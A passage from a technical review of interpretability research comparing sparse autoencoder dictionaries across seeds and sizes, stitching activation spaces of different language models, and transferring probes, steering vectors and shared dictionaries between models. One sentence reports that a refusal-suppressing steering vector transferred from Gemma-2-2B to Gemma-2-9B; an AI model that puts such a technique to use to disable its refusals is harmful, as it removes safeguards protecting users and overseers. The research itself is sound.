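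Gerasimov and colleagues compare only decoder vectors and let several features share a partner. Both groups found that one-to-one assignment gives nearly the same matches. Requiring the encoder vectors to agree as well can greatly reduce the number of matches. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, applied both rules to ordinary TopK SAEs for Pythia-70m. Just under 10% of the features had a match by decoder vector alone, and under 2% met Paulo and Belrose's stricter rule.

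The Llama dictionaries were also eight times as large as the GPT-2 ones, and Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries overlap less. That pattern does not always hold. When Gerasimov and colleagues quadrupled the dictionary size, the unstable share fell from 22% to 9% in layer 4 of GPT-2 but rose from 6% to 47% in layer 7 of Pythia-160m. Nobody has measured how much rule, model and size each contribute to the gap between the two headline figures.

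| Study | Model | Features | Vectors compared | Matches required in | Share matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,072 | encoder and decoder | one other SAE | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160m | 32,768 | encoder and decoder | one other SAE | 42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | decoder | one other SAE (average of 95) | 75% |
| Lim and colleagues, k = 64 | Pythia-70m | 8,192 | decoder | both of two other SAEs | 64% |
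| Lim and colleagues, k = 256 | Pythia-70m | 8,192 | decoder | both of two other SAEs | 3% |

The last two rows differ only in k, the number of features the SAE may use at once. With k = 256, most features were never active, and only about 16% of the rest were stable. The stable share also rose with training, from 15% after 50 million tokens to 76% after a billion, among the features that Lim and colleagues could classify as stable or unstable. Jedryszek and Crook studied the same layer of the same model with a dictionary twice as large, and found a rate of under 10% using the same decoder threshold as the 64% in the table.

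Changing the type of SAE can raise the rate further. With the ReLU SAE described earlier, which penalises activity instead of fixing k, Gerasimov and colleagues found 81% of features stable and almost none unstable. But its explained variance was lower, at 0.83 compared with 0.89 for TopK at similar sparsity.

### Same direction, different effect

Features that match in direction may still not match closely enough for practical use. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) removed a feature from a vision model's activations, separately removed the matching feature found by another SAE, and compared how each removal changed the model's output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first. Depending on the model, layer and dictionary size, 12% to 70% of the matched pairs passed. None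 passed when Li shuffled the partners, so the matches were far better than chance.

The same error can be calculated at the layer where the features are removed. It is

1 + r² − 2rcρ

where c is the cosine similarity of the decoder vectors, ρ is the cosine similarity of the two features' strengths across the input, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. Suppose two features are always active together and equally strong, so that ρ = r = 1, but c is only 0.7. The error is 1 + 1 − 1.4 = 0.6, well above the limit of 0.25. Such a pair would count as a match for Gerasimov and colleagues, yet removing one feature would not do the same thing to the layer as removing the other. Li's SAEs were for vision models and had many features active at once, so the pass rates may not carry over to language models, but the arithmetic does.

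### Dictionaries of different sizes

Dictionaries can differ because of their size as well as their seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) argue that no size makes a dictionary canonical, meaning unique, complete and atomic (its features cannot be divided further).

One test of completeness is to insert features from a larger GPT-2 dictionary into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the new feature carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked. Reconstruction usually improved when the inserted feature's closest counterpart had a similarity below 0.7. In one dictionary, 657 of the 1,536 features had no close counterpart in a dictionary half the size, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure".

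Larger dictionaries are more complete, but their features are often combinations of simpler ones. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six features can describe every coloured shape with two active features. A dictionary of nine can have one feature for each combination, such as "blue square", so only one is active at a time, which lowers the sparsity penalty. Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE on the decoder vectors of the first. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people and Germany, among others. These decompositions are approximate, since the second SAE explained 55% of the variance in the decoder vectors.

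Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, defend the opposite view. They prove that if a model's representations are sparse sums of fixed features, then under certain conditions larger dictionaries recover more of these features, starting with the most common. They tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the features in a dictionary of 4,096 had a match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072. Some general features disappeared at medium sizes and returned at larger ones. For example, features for "ab", "ap" and so on temporarily replaced a feature for words beginning with "a". The general features did not disappear when the medium dictionaries could use more features at once, so Peng and colleagues attribute the disappearance to excessive sparsity.

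The two results are easier to reconcile than the two conclusions. Many common features recur across dictionary sizes, while the rest depend on how many features the dictionary has and how many it can use at once. No current method reliably produces a canonical dictionary, which matters more for comparing models than whether one exists in principle.

### Attempts to make dictionaries agree

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that researchers should treat consistency as a goal in its own right. They adapt a theorem about when a sparse dictionary is unique. Suppose no two different combinations of at most k features produce the same activation, and the data contain enough different combinations. Then any two such dictionaries of the same size that reconstruct every activation perfectly from at most k features are identical except for the order and scale of their features.

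Real SAEs do not reconstruct perfectly, and nobody knows the right dictionary size. In simulations with 80 true features, dictionaries of 160 recovered the true features with an average cosine similarity of 0.95, but two of these dictionaries had an average similarity of only 0.77 to each other. The spare capacity leaves several good candidates for the same true feature, and different runs learn different ones. With 800 true features and dictionaries of only 80, the average similarity was 0.75 to the true features and 0.60 between dictionaries.

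On Pythia-160m, matched features from well-tuned TopK SAEs had an average cosine similarity of 0.80, which does not mean that 80% of the features match. The average was 0.51 for the rarest features and 0.96 for the most common. Song and colleagues also found TopK SAEs more consistent than standard ReLU SAEs, whereas Paulo and Belrose report the reverse, as do Gerasimov and colleagues. The results may differ because Song and colleagues' standard SAEs had many rarely active features, which lowered the average.

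Marks, Paren and colleagues (2024) change the training itself. In *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders*, they train several SAEs together with an objective that favors similar features. In a test with known true features, the learned features that were more similar across SAEs also tended to be closer to the true ones. The correlation was 0.625 for ordinary SAEs and slightly higher, 0.668, for those trained together.

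Jedryszek and Crook add a penalty on the size of the SAE's weights. By the strict rule, this raised the shared portion of the active features in Pythia-70m from under 2% to about 35%, but it also eliminated about 90% of the features. They suspect that much of the benefit comes from having a smaller dictionary.

Gerasimov and colleagues instead pool the features of many SAEs, remove duplicates, and initialize a new SAE with the 16,384 features most likely to reappear. After brief further training, the new SAE reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable features. Some features became less stable during that training, which suggests that unstable directions help with reconstruction. The method requires training many SAEs for each model.

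### The same-model baseline

A match rate between two models means little until we compare it with the rate for two dictionaries of one model. Suppose that 28% of a source's features have a match in a derivative's dictionary. That indicates almost no difference between the models if two dictionaries of the source share 30% of their features, but a large difference if they share 75%. Wang and colleagues provided such a baseline for Pythia and Mamba, but many comparisons lack one. Peng and colleagues, for example, report about 11,000 matches between the 131,072-feature dictionaries of their two embedding models, or 8%. Whether 8% is low depends on how many matches the same rule would find between two dictionaries of that size for one model.

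The baseline has to use the same dictionary size, SAE type, sparsity, training text and matching rule as the comparison itself. The order of the training text also matters. Lim and colleagues warn that their SAEs probably match more easily because they all saw the data in the same order, and the same caveat applies to the SAEs of Gerasimov and colleagues. Shared starting weights can also make SAEs match more easily. Paulo and Belrose learned that Google had used a single seed for every SAE in Gemma Scope, its public collection for the Gemma 2 models, and they think this probably contributed to published matches between neighbouring layers.

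A feature's reappearance probability also determines how informative its absence is. Suppose a derivative had exactly the same features as its source, and we trained two new dictionaries on it. A feature with a reappearance probability of 0.3 would be missing from both 49% of the time, so its absence would be almost no evidence of a difference. A feature with a probability of 0.95 would be missing from both only 0.25% of the time. Among 8,000 such features, about 20 would still be missing by chance, so only a clearly larger number would indicate a real difference. Applying the source's own dictionary to the derivative avoids the need for a second seed, but it only works if the two models' coordinates still agree.

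Comparing the subspace that the unstable features span may work better than comparing the features one by one, because the subspace recurs across dictionaries when the individual features do not. This comparison is coarser, since two models could use the same subspace for different concepts. If the models have different coordinates, it also requires a map from one activation space to the other.

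## Linear maps between the activation spaces of two models

The simplest map that can do this is affine, meaning it multiplies an activation by a matrix and adds a fixed vector. Model stitching means learning such a map from a layer of one model to a layer of another, so that a computation can start in one model and finish in the other. An affine map can rotate a space, stretch it and change its number of dimensions, so it works for models with different coordinates and widths. This flexibility also makes its success harder to interpret.

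### Training a stitch

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, stitch a small model A to a larger model B from the same family. They fix a layer of A and choose the layer of B whose activations have the highest SVCCA score with it. For layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, this is layer 33 of Gemma-2-9B. They then run both models on 180,000 web texts and record A's activation x and B's activation y at every token. From these pairs they learn one map up and one map down:

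T↑(x) = Ux + u

T↓(y) = Vy + v

For the Gemma pair, U has 3,584 rows and 2,304 columns, and V the reverse. Training adjusts both maps together to minimise

L = MSE(T↑(x), y) + MSE(T↓(y), x) + α·MSE(T↓(T↑(x)), x) + α·MSE(T↑(T↓(y)), y)

where MSE is the mean squared difference between the coordinates of two vectors. The first two terms reward each map for predicting the other model's activation. The last two penalise the maps for failing to invert each other, and Chen and colleagues give them equal weight (α = 1). The objective ignores the models' predictions, which avoids the cost of computing gradients through their upper layers.

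The test of the upward map runs A up to the chosen layer, maps its activations, and passes them through B's remaining layers. The measure is next-token loss, the average negative log probability the model gives to the actual next token. The percentages compare each result with that of the unaltered model whose later layers finish the computation.

| Models A and B | A alone | B alone | Mapped up (A to B) | Mapped down (B to A) | Round trip from A | Round trip from B |
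|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m and 160m | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 (+27%) | 4.21 (+17%) | 3.62 (under +1%) | 3.29 (+4.7%) |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 (+11%) | 3.35 (+9.1%) | 3.07 (under +1%) | 2.81 (+1.4%) |
| Gemma-2-2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 (+39%) | 2.73 (+8.3%) | 2.53 (under +1%) | 2.66 (+13%) |

In the GPT-2 pair, the model stitched from A to B does almost exactly as well as A alone. In the other two pairs, the stitched models do worse than either original. From Gemma-2-2B to 9B, the loss is 0.92 higher than the 9B model's, so the typical probability of the right token is about 2.5 times lower. Chen and colleagues describe the stitched models as close to the originals, with the smaller model as the bottleneck, but that description fits only the GPT-2 pair.

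The round trips lose much less, but they are an easier test. All the information comes from the model that finishes the computation, so the other model's space only has to hold it in any form the return map can decode. Suppose A stores three colours in two dimensions, and B stores them the same way but uses a third dimension for glossiness. The upward map sends (x₁, x₂) to (x₁, x₂, 0), and the downward map drops the third coordinate. The trip from A to B and back is then perfect, even though A doesn't represent glossiness. A near-perfect round trip from the smaller model therefore does not show that the stitch captured all of the larger model's features. The round trip from the larger model is more informative, because it would lose features like glossiness that the smaller model lacks. For Gemma, this trip raises the loss by 13%.

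### Turning one model's SAE into another's

A stitch can also carry a whole dictionary across. Take an SAE for model A that also adds a fixed vector g to its reconstructions:

c = ReLU(Ex + b), x̂ = Dc + g

To apply it to an activation y of model B, map y down to A, run the SAE, and map the reconstruction back up:

c = ReLU(E(Vy + v) + b) = ReLU((EV)y + (Ev + b))

ŷ = U(Dc + g) + u = (UD)c + (Ug + u)

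This is an SAE for model B with encoder EV and dictionary UD, so each decoder vector dᵢ becomes Udᵢ. The derivation also works with other activation functions, such as TopK.

The new SAE cannot use all of B's dimensions. Every vector Udᵢ is a weighted sum of U's columns, and U has only as many columns as A has dimensions. The decoder matrix's rank is therefore at most A's width, however many features the dictionary holds. The Gemma dictionary, for example, spans at most 2,304 of the 9B model's 3,584 dimensions. The encoder matrix has the same rank limit because it responds only to the part of B's activations that the map down to A preserves.

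| SAE moved from A to B | Unexplained variance in A | Unexplained variance in B | Rise in loss in A | Rise in loss in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m to 160m | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 2.16 |
| GPT-2 small to medium | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.96 |
| Gemma-2-2B to 9B | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.85 |

The last two columns give the rise in next-token loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation. Chen and colleagues think the limited rank explains only part of this rise. McCann's rotation between two copies of Pythia-70m lost almost no explained variance, so models of different sizes appear to differ more than models that differ only in their random seed.

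The transferred SAE is more useful as a starting point for further training. On Pythia-160m, it reached about 90% explained variance with 30–50% less computation than an SAE with random starting weights, including the computation for the stitch. Its decoder vectors also turned less during training, which suggests that many of them started near useful directions. The transfer saves computation overall only if the small model's SAE already exists, since training that SAE takes more computation than the transfer saves.

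### Probes and steering vectors

A probe is a linear classifier that detects a concept from the dot product of an activation with a direction w. Applied to a B activation after the map down, it computes

w·(Vy + v) = (Vᵀw)·y + w·v

so in model B the probe's direction is Vᵀw. A steering vector follows a different rule. It is a difference between two activations, so the fixed vector u cancels, and a steering vector s becomes Us.

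Chen and colleagues transferred probes from Pythia-70m to Pythia-160m on eight classification tasks. A probe that read the whole activation was about as accurate as one trained directly on the larger model. Probes that used only a few SAE features beat probes that used random features on most tasks, but did poorly at recognising programming languages and human languages. Retraining these probes on the same transferred features made them nearly as accurate as probes built on the larger model's own SAE, so the features were mostly still useful and the main problem was the old classifier weights.

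Steering was meant to make Gemma answer in a target language that the prompt did not ask for. The steering vector is the average difference between activations on text in the target language and on English text. The table gives the percentage of 163 prompts that Gemma answered in the target language, for nine of the twenty languages.

| Language | 2B, own vector | 2B, vector from 9B | 9B, own vector | 9B, vector from 2B |
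|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81 | 79 | 85 | 83 |
| Spanish | 74 | 69 | 80 | 69 |
| French | 83 | 77 | 9 | 69 |
| Dutch | 67 | 64 | 9 | 53 |
| Swedish | 69 | 48 | 79 | 31 |
| Greek | 85 | 48 | 87 | 4 |
| Czech | 42 | 2 | 55 | 0 |
| Hungarian | 72 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Latvian | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

German, Spanish, French, Italian, Dutch and Portuguese vectors from the 9B model worked nearly as well in the 2B model as its own. Czech, Hungarian, Bulgarian and Baltic-language vectors hardly transferred, although the 2B model's own vectors worked for those languages. Vectors for languages more common on the web transferred better. The stitch was trained on mostly English web text, so the failures may be due to having little Czech or Latvian in the training data rather than a real difference between the models.

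The 9B model's own vectors worked on at most 9% of prompts for nine languages, yet vectors from the smaller model worked well for four of those languages. The nine are consecutive when the languages are sorted by code, from French (fr) to Romanian (ro), so the low success rates look more like a fault in the experiment than a property of the languages. Averages over all languages therefore make the transfer to the 9B model look better than it is.

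Steering the instruction-tuned Gemma models to follow formatting instructions transferred less well. Chen and colleagues suspect that the chat template is the cause, because its special tokens never appeared in the text used to train the stitch. The training text for a stitch between a chat model and its derivative would have to include those tokens.

### Which features transfer best

To find out which kinds of features transfer well, Chen and colleagues had a language model rewrite sentences, keeping the structure but changing the content. For example, a sentence about buying fruit became one about fostering animals. They called features structural if they were active on every version of a sentence, such as a feature for the last comma in a list, and semantic otherwise. For each feature, they multiplied its strength at a token by its direct effect on the score of the next token. They then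 measured how well these products correlated between the original feature in GPT-2 small and its transferred copy in GPT-2 medium.

Structural features transferred more consistently than semantic ones, which tended to transfer either very well or badly. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models use their extra dimensions mostly for more specific meanings. The labels are noisy, though, and the correlation measures how well the stitch preserves a feature, not whether that feature appears in a dictionary trained on the larger model.

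A few features with known functions kept those functions after transfer. Two features that regulate how confident GPT-2 small is in its predictions had the same characteristic properties after transfer. Another feature, which makes an attention head less active, did the same to a head in GPT-2 medium, but it also made a different head more active, which Chen and colleagues could not explain.

### When a map succeeds for the wrong reasons

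Many stitching studies train the map to make the combined network perform well on a task. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, show that good performance can be weak evidence that the two networks represent similar things. They took a network trained only on plain coloured squares and stitched it into one trained on greyscale handwritten digits, with each colour standing for a digit. The combined network classified the colours with 100% accuracy, above the digit network's own 99.0% on digits. They then replaced the first network with random noise in ten clusters, and the stitch still worked, because it only had to map each cluster to a region that the second network would label with the right digit. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* attributes the problem to the method not accounting for which input changes each model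 ignores.

Chen and colleagues avoid the worst of this problem by training their maps to reproduce the other model's activations. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2024) compared maps trained this way with maps trained on the task, using image classifiers. One basic check is whether each layer of a network is rated most similar to itself. Maps trained on the task passed for 64% of layers in a convolutional network and only 24% in a vision transformer, because they produced activations unlike any that the receiving layers normally get. Maps trained to match activations passed every time. Their fitting error also identified the corresponding layer in a separately trained network in 92.5% of cases for convolutional networks, but in only 25% for transformers. Matching activations is therefore the better criterion, though it is still unreliable for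 finding corresponding layers in transformers.

A linear map with many parameters can partly fit even unrelated data. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (Bello, Das and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an affine map relates models with the same tokenizer and training data. As one piece of evidence, the paper fits a linear map from the 16,384 decoder vectors of a Gemma-2-9B dictionary to those of a Gemma-2-2B dictionary, pairing the vectors by their position in each list. The remaining error had a norm of about 114, which the paper describes as low. But if every decoder vector has length one, as is usual, the whole target matrix has a norm of only √16,384 = 128. With 3,584 input dimensions, a fit to unrelated vectors would explain about 3,584/16,384 = 22% of the squared norm by chance and leave an error of about 113. The reported error is therefore about what unrelated pairs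 would produce. Random matrices gave larger errors, but that comparison is fair only if their entries are similar in size to those of the decoder matrices.

Their steering experiments are better evidence. A vector that suppresses refusals worked in Gemma-2-9B both when it came from that model and when an affine map carried it over from the 2B model. The map was not trained on this vector, so a chance fit would be unlikely to carry it over and change the model's behaviour in a predictable way.

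### Transfer between model families

Chen and colleagues stitched only models from the same family, which share a tokenizer and training data, so their results could reflect those shared features rather than anything universal. Other studies have transferred interventions between families. *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts* (2025) reports that linear maps carry steering vectors between diverse models, including from smaller to larger ones. Agarwal (2026) translated steering directions between all 20 ordered pairs of five models, according to *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026). Translated directions won 71.0% of comparisons and the target models' own directions won 68.0%, a difference that was not significant. A baseline won 65.7%, so this measure hardly distinguishes good steering from bad.

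*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) tests this more carefully on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. Sadeghi and Becker fitted affine maps on neutral text and used them to transfer directions for truthfulness and sentiment between models, with the same two rules for probes and steering vectors as above. Transferred probes kept 81–91% of the advantage over guessing that the target model's own probes had. This range overstates the transfer because the target's own probes were nearly perfect. On a scale without this ceiling, the transferred probes kept 65–79%. Transferred steering vectors had 44–93% of the effect of the target's own vectors when both disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text equally.

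The maps fitted rather poorly, explaining 48–70% of the variance on new neutral text but only 13–47% on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment. Evidently a concept can transfer even when the map misses most of what distinguishes those texts, so successful transfer of a few directions is weak evidence that the rest of the space transfers too. Sadeghi and Becker add that part of the loss in steering may come from the maps.

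Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Ventriloquist LLMs*, found that affine maps between model families work only at the last one or two layers. When they mapped the final activations of Qwen2.5-7B into Llama 3 8B's output matrix, the combination answered 68 of 100 multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 70 for Qwen alone and 58 for Llama. When they mapped activations from the middle layers instead, it answered none correctly. They take this as evidence that the models share an output format rather than a way of reasoning. But the test is a poor one for the middle layers, because it decodes the mapped activations through the output matrix, which normally receives only last-layer activations. Sadeghi and Becker's maps worked a little under halfway through each model's layers. Gorbett and Jana also found that the quality of generated text correlated with how often the two tokenizers split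 text in the same way (0.90 across 23 pairs of models).

A whole dictionary can also work across model families. In *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026), each model has its own adapters into and out of a shared space, and a single SAE in that space works for Llama, Qwen3, SmolLM2, Falcon3 and OLMo. It kept 93.8–98.8% of the usefulness of SAEs trained separately on each model, even for OLMo, which was not used to train it. But the scale is lenient, because a score of zero means raising the loss as much as replacing the activation with zeros would. If zeros raised the loss by 10, a model's own SAE by 0.2 and the shared SAE by 0.5, the shared SAE would score 97% despite raising the loss 2.5 times as much as the model's own SAE.

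Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, avoided an overly flexible map by allowing only rotations. They tested 56 ordered pairs of language models from different families. For each word, they computed the direction at a given layer that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. They fitted a rotation on 6,000 words and used it to map the directions of 300 other words into the second model. Steering towards "dog" should also make "puppy" more likely than "carburetor", so they compared the side effects of each mapped direction on 2,499 words with the side effects of the second model's own direction. The correlation was 0.78 in the middle layers, compared with 0.85 for an unrestricted linear map and about zero when they shuffled the words. Some of this agreement comes from the vocabulary alone, since a linear map fitted only to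 the models' output matrices reached 0.68.

If a rotation largely aligns the activation spaces of models from different companies, then a good rotation between a suspected derivative and its source is weak evidence of descent. The evidence would be stronger if the two models' activations matched without any map, as they do for a copy quantized by plain rounding.

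## Universal sparse autoencoders: one set of concepts for several models

A universal sparse autoencoder (USAE) learns one set of features for several models at once. This avoids the matching step needed when pairing dictionaries or fitting maps, which both start from features learned on one model alone. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) introduced the method for vision models in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*. The aim is for a given feature, such as feature 12, to stand for the same concept in every model, although each model has its own decoder vector for it.

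### One encoder at a time

The models may differ in width, but they must process the same inputs, such as patches of the same images. Each model i has its own encoder (Eᵢ, bᵢ) and its own decoder Dᵢ, and all the encoders compute strengths for the same list of features. Training repeats four steps:

1. Pick one model i at random.
2. Encode its activation xᵢ, keeping only the k strongest features: c = TopK(Eᵢ(xᵢ − bᵢ)).
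3. Reconstruct every model's activation from these strengths: x̂ⱼ = Dⱼc for each model j.
4. Add up the reconstruction errors of all the models, and adjust encoder i and decoder i to reduce the total.

A small example shows why this pushes each feature towards one meaning. Suppose model A represents red as (1, 0) and blue as (0, 1), while model B represents red as (0, 0, 1) and blue as (0, 1, 0). A uses feature 1 for red and feature 2 for blue, but B's decoder uses feature 1 for blue and feature 2 for red. On a red patch, A's encoder gives c = (1, 0), which B's decoder turns into blue, (0, 1, 0). The squared error is 2, twice that of an all-zero reconstruction. Because each update changes A's encoder and decoder together, training can move red to feature 2 in model A, which removes B's error without worsening A's reconstruction.

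The pressure is indirect, because nothing requires two encoders to activate the same features on the same patch.

### How universal the features are

Thasarathan and colleagues trained a USAE with 6,144 features on the final layers of three models. DINOv2 learned from images without labels, SigLIP from images paired with text, and ViT from labelled images. With each model's own encoder, the USAE explained 77% of the variance in DINOv2's activations, 61% in SigLIP's and 59% in ViT's. SAEs trained separately on each model explained about 80%, 70% and 70%. Feature strengths from one model's encoder also reconstructed the other models' activations better than a constant guess.

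The first measure of universality is firing entropy, which compares how often a feature is active in each of the M models:

FE = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …) / log M

Here pᵢ is the share of the feature's activity that occurs in model i. The score is 1 if the feature is equally frequent in all models and 0 if it is active in only one. A feature that is equally frequent in two of three models and inactive in the third scores 0.63. More than 1,000 features scored close to 1, a second group scored around 0.6, and few scored below 0.2.

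A feature can fire equally often in all three models but on different patches. Thasarathan and colleagues therefore also measured co-firing, the share of a feature's activity in one model that coincides with its activity in all the others. Co-firing averaged only 0.27 for DINOv2, 0.33 for ViT and 0.34 for SigLIP, but it was above 0.5 for roughly the 100 features that contributed most, on average, to the reconstruction.

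The number of co-firings correlated with importance at 0.63, and at 0.89 among features with at least 1,000 co-firings. Thasarathan and colleagues conclude that the most important concepts are also the most universal. But a feature that is active more often has more chances to co-fire and contributes more on average, so frequency alone would produce part of the correlation.

### Features without an independent counterpart

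Thasarathan and colleagues also trained a separate SAE on each model and used the Hungarian algorithm to pair each SAE's decoder vectors with the USAE's. They counted a pair as a match if its cosine similarity was above 0.5. Of the universal features, 38% had a match in ViT's SAE, 26% in DINOv2's and 23% in SigLIP's, while no random vectors met the threshold.

They suggest that the unmatched majority includes shared concepts that separate training may miss. But random vectors are a weak baseline, since two SAEs trained on the same model from different seeds also differ a great deal. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, measured this for DINOv2 and found an average cosine similarity of only 0.54 between matched features. (Their remedy raised the average to 0.93, but *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) attributes the gain to starting every run from the same dictionary.)

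The corresponding average between the USAE and DINOv2's own SAE appears to be 0.36, against 0.13 for random vectors. Universal training therefore seems to change the dictionary more than a new seed does. The comparison is rough because Fel and colleagues used dictionaries of 2,000 features instead of 6,144, and larger dictionaries often overlap less.

The most universal features also had the closest matches in separate SAEs. For the 1,000 features that co-fired most, the average similarity rose to 0.65 for DINOv2, 0.52 for ViT and 0.40 for SigLIP. The unmatched features are therefore less likely to be mainly new shared concepts. Many may instead be less universal, or reflect arbitrary choices among equally good dictionaries.

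### SPARC: the same active features in every model

*SPARC* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini, 2025) forces the models to use the same features. It adds up the models' raw scores for each feature and selects the k features with the highest totals. Each model keeps its own strengths for the selected features and sets all others to zero.

Suppose k = 1 and there are three features:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
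|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Model B | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Total | 1.1 | 1.5 | 0.9 |

Separate selection would activate feature 1 in A and feature 3 in B. Global selection activates feature 2 in both, although it is neither model's best feature. SPARC also adds a cross-reconstruction loss, which penalises errors when one model's feature strengths pass through another model's decoder. Unlike a USAE, SPARC encodes every model's activations at every step and covers every ordered pair of models, so the computation grows with the square of the number of models.

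The experiments used DINOv2 and the image and text encoders of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. For each feature, Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues took the 50 test items that activated it most in each model and counted their image labels. They then compared the counts a and b from two models by their Jaccard similarity,

J = Σ min(a, b) / Σ max(a, b)

where the sums run over all labels. It is 1 for identical counts and 0 if no label occurs in both.

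| Selection of features | Cross-reconstruction loss | Jaccard similarity | Features active in all three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global (SPARC) | yes | 0.80 | 84% |
| Global | no | 0.73 | 98% |
| Separate | yes | 0.26 | 44% |
| Separate | no | 0.17 | 86% |
| USAE | – | 0.22 | 45% |

Most of the gain comes from global selection. Some of it is automatic, because selecting a feature for one model also selects it for the others on the same image, so that image's labels enter both counts.

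SPARC also explained more variance than the USAE, 0.69 against 0.41 when each model's own strengths were used and 0.51 against 0.29 across models. This comparison may have put the USAE at a disadvantage, since it explained only 11% of DINOv2's variance, far below the 77% that Thasarathan and colleagues reported with a different version of the model and different data. Global selection also lowered the explained variance for CLIP's text encoder, from 0.87 with separate selection to 0.73.

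### Selecting features from one model alone

An SAE for a single model should work without running all the others. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) tested this on four language models with about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families. Because the models have different tokenizers, it divided each text into stretches that end at a token boundary in every model and compared the activations at those points. The comparison therefore isn't limited to models that share a tokenizer, as Lan and colleagues' was.

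They retrained both earlier methods and added their own, SharedSAE. It rescales each model's scores before adding them together, so a model with large activations cannot dominate the selection of features. In half of the training steps, one randomly chosen model selects the features for all four models. The table gives the average explained variance.

| Dictionary | All models select together | Each model selects alone |
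|---|---|---|
| Separate SAEs | – | 0.83 |
| SharedSAE | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| USAE | – | 0.76 |
| SPARC | 0.73 | 0.61 |

SPARC's explained variance fell most on Gemma, from 0.63 to 0.25. Its feature strengths correlated better across models than SharedSAE's when features were selected jointly, but worse when they were selected separately for each model. High agreement under joint selection therefore comes partly from the selection rule.

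SharedSAE's features agree across models even when each model selects features on its own. In that case, a feature's strengths in different models typically had a correlation of 0.79, about 1.8 times as high as for separate SAEs matched afterwards. A score for each feature's effect on the output had a correlation of only 0.48 between models, so Ognev and colleagues do not claim that a shared feature has the same function in every model.

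*One Adapter Pair per Model* also found close agreement between models, using a single SAE in a shared space. On matched text, the sets of 32 active features in two models had an average Jaccard similarity of about 0.60, or 24 features in common, compared with about 0.001 by chance. However, the study included only models that a linear map could connect well to Llama, and this screen rejected five candidates, including Gemma-3-4B and Mistral-7B. The agreement was therefore measured only on models already known to be easy to align. SharedSAE worked on a smaller Gemma 3 model, so failing the screen does not prove that a model lacks shared concepts.

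### The gated bottleneck dictionary

Zhu and Luo (2026) object in *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* that USAEs and SPARC align only the indices of features. Feature 12 may mean "dog" in every model, but each model still has a separate decoder vector for it. Their method uses one encoder and one shared dictionary for all the models, plus a private dictionary for each model.

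Fixed random matrices first bring all activations to the same width. The encoder computes the strengths c, and a learned gate g, with a value between 0 and 1 for each feature, divides them between the two dictionaries:

x̂ᵢ = D(g ⊙ c) + Pᵢ((1 − g) ⊙ c)

D is the shared dictionary, Pᵢ is model i's private dictionary, and ⊙ is feature-by-feature multiplication. A gate value near 1 assigns a feature to the shared dictionary. The loss penalises errors in both the full reconstruction and the reconstruction from the shared part alone. It also penalises gate values near 0.5 and differences between models in the strengths of the shared features on the same input.

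On ViT, SigLIP and DINOv2, the full reconstruction explained 60% of the variance and the shared part alone explained 54%. Zhu and Luo compared the 54% with cross-reconstruction scores of 41% for SPARC and 20% for the USAE. This comparison favours their method because its shared part uses strengths computed from the model being reconstructed, while cross-reconstruction uses another model's strengths. When every method used the model's own strengths, the USAE explained 61% and SPARC 55%, so the new method had no clear advantage.

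A classifier trained on the shared reconstructions reached 86% accuracy, compared with 78% for SPARC and 72% for the USAE. But these reconstructions appear to combine all three models, and ViT's activations alone gave 85% after the random projection.

A harder test is to take the shared reconstruction of an image in one model and search for the closest one in another. In a version with four models and about 5,000 images, the closest reconstruction was of the same image 3% of the time. Chance would give 0.02%, so the dictionary captures something the models have in common, but the rate should be far higher if two models had nearly the same shared description of each image.

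The design makes such agreement difficult. Searching with the randomly projected activations did no better than chance, which suggests that the three models' activations for one image are unrelated at that stage. A single vector can explain at most a third of the variance in three unrelated activations of equal size (the best choice is their average). The shared dictionary explains more than half, so it must use different features, or different strengths, for different models. Zhu and Luo found the same trade-off between agreement and reconstruction in training, where giving more weight to either one worsened the other. A feature's presence in the shared dictionary therefore does not mean that all the models use it.

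### What the objective favours and hides

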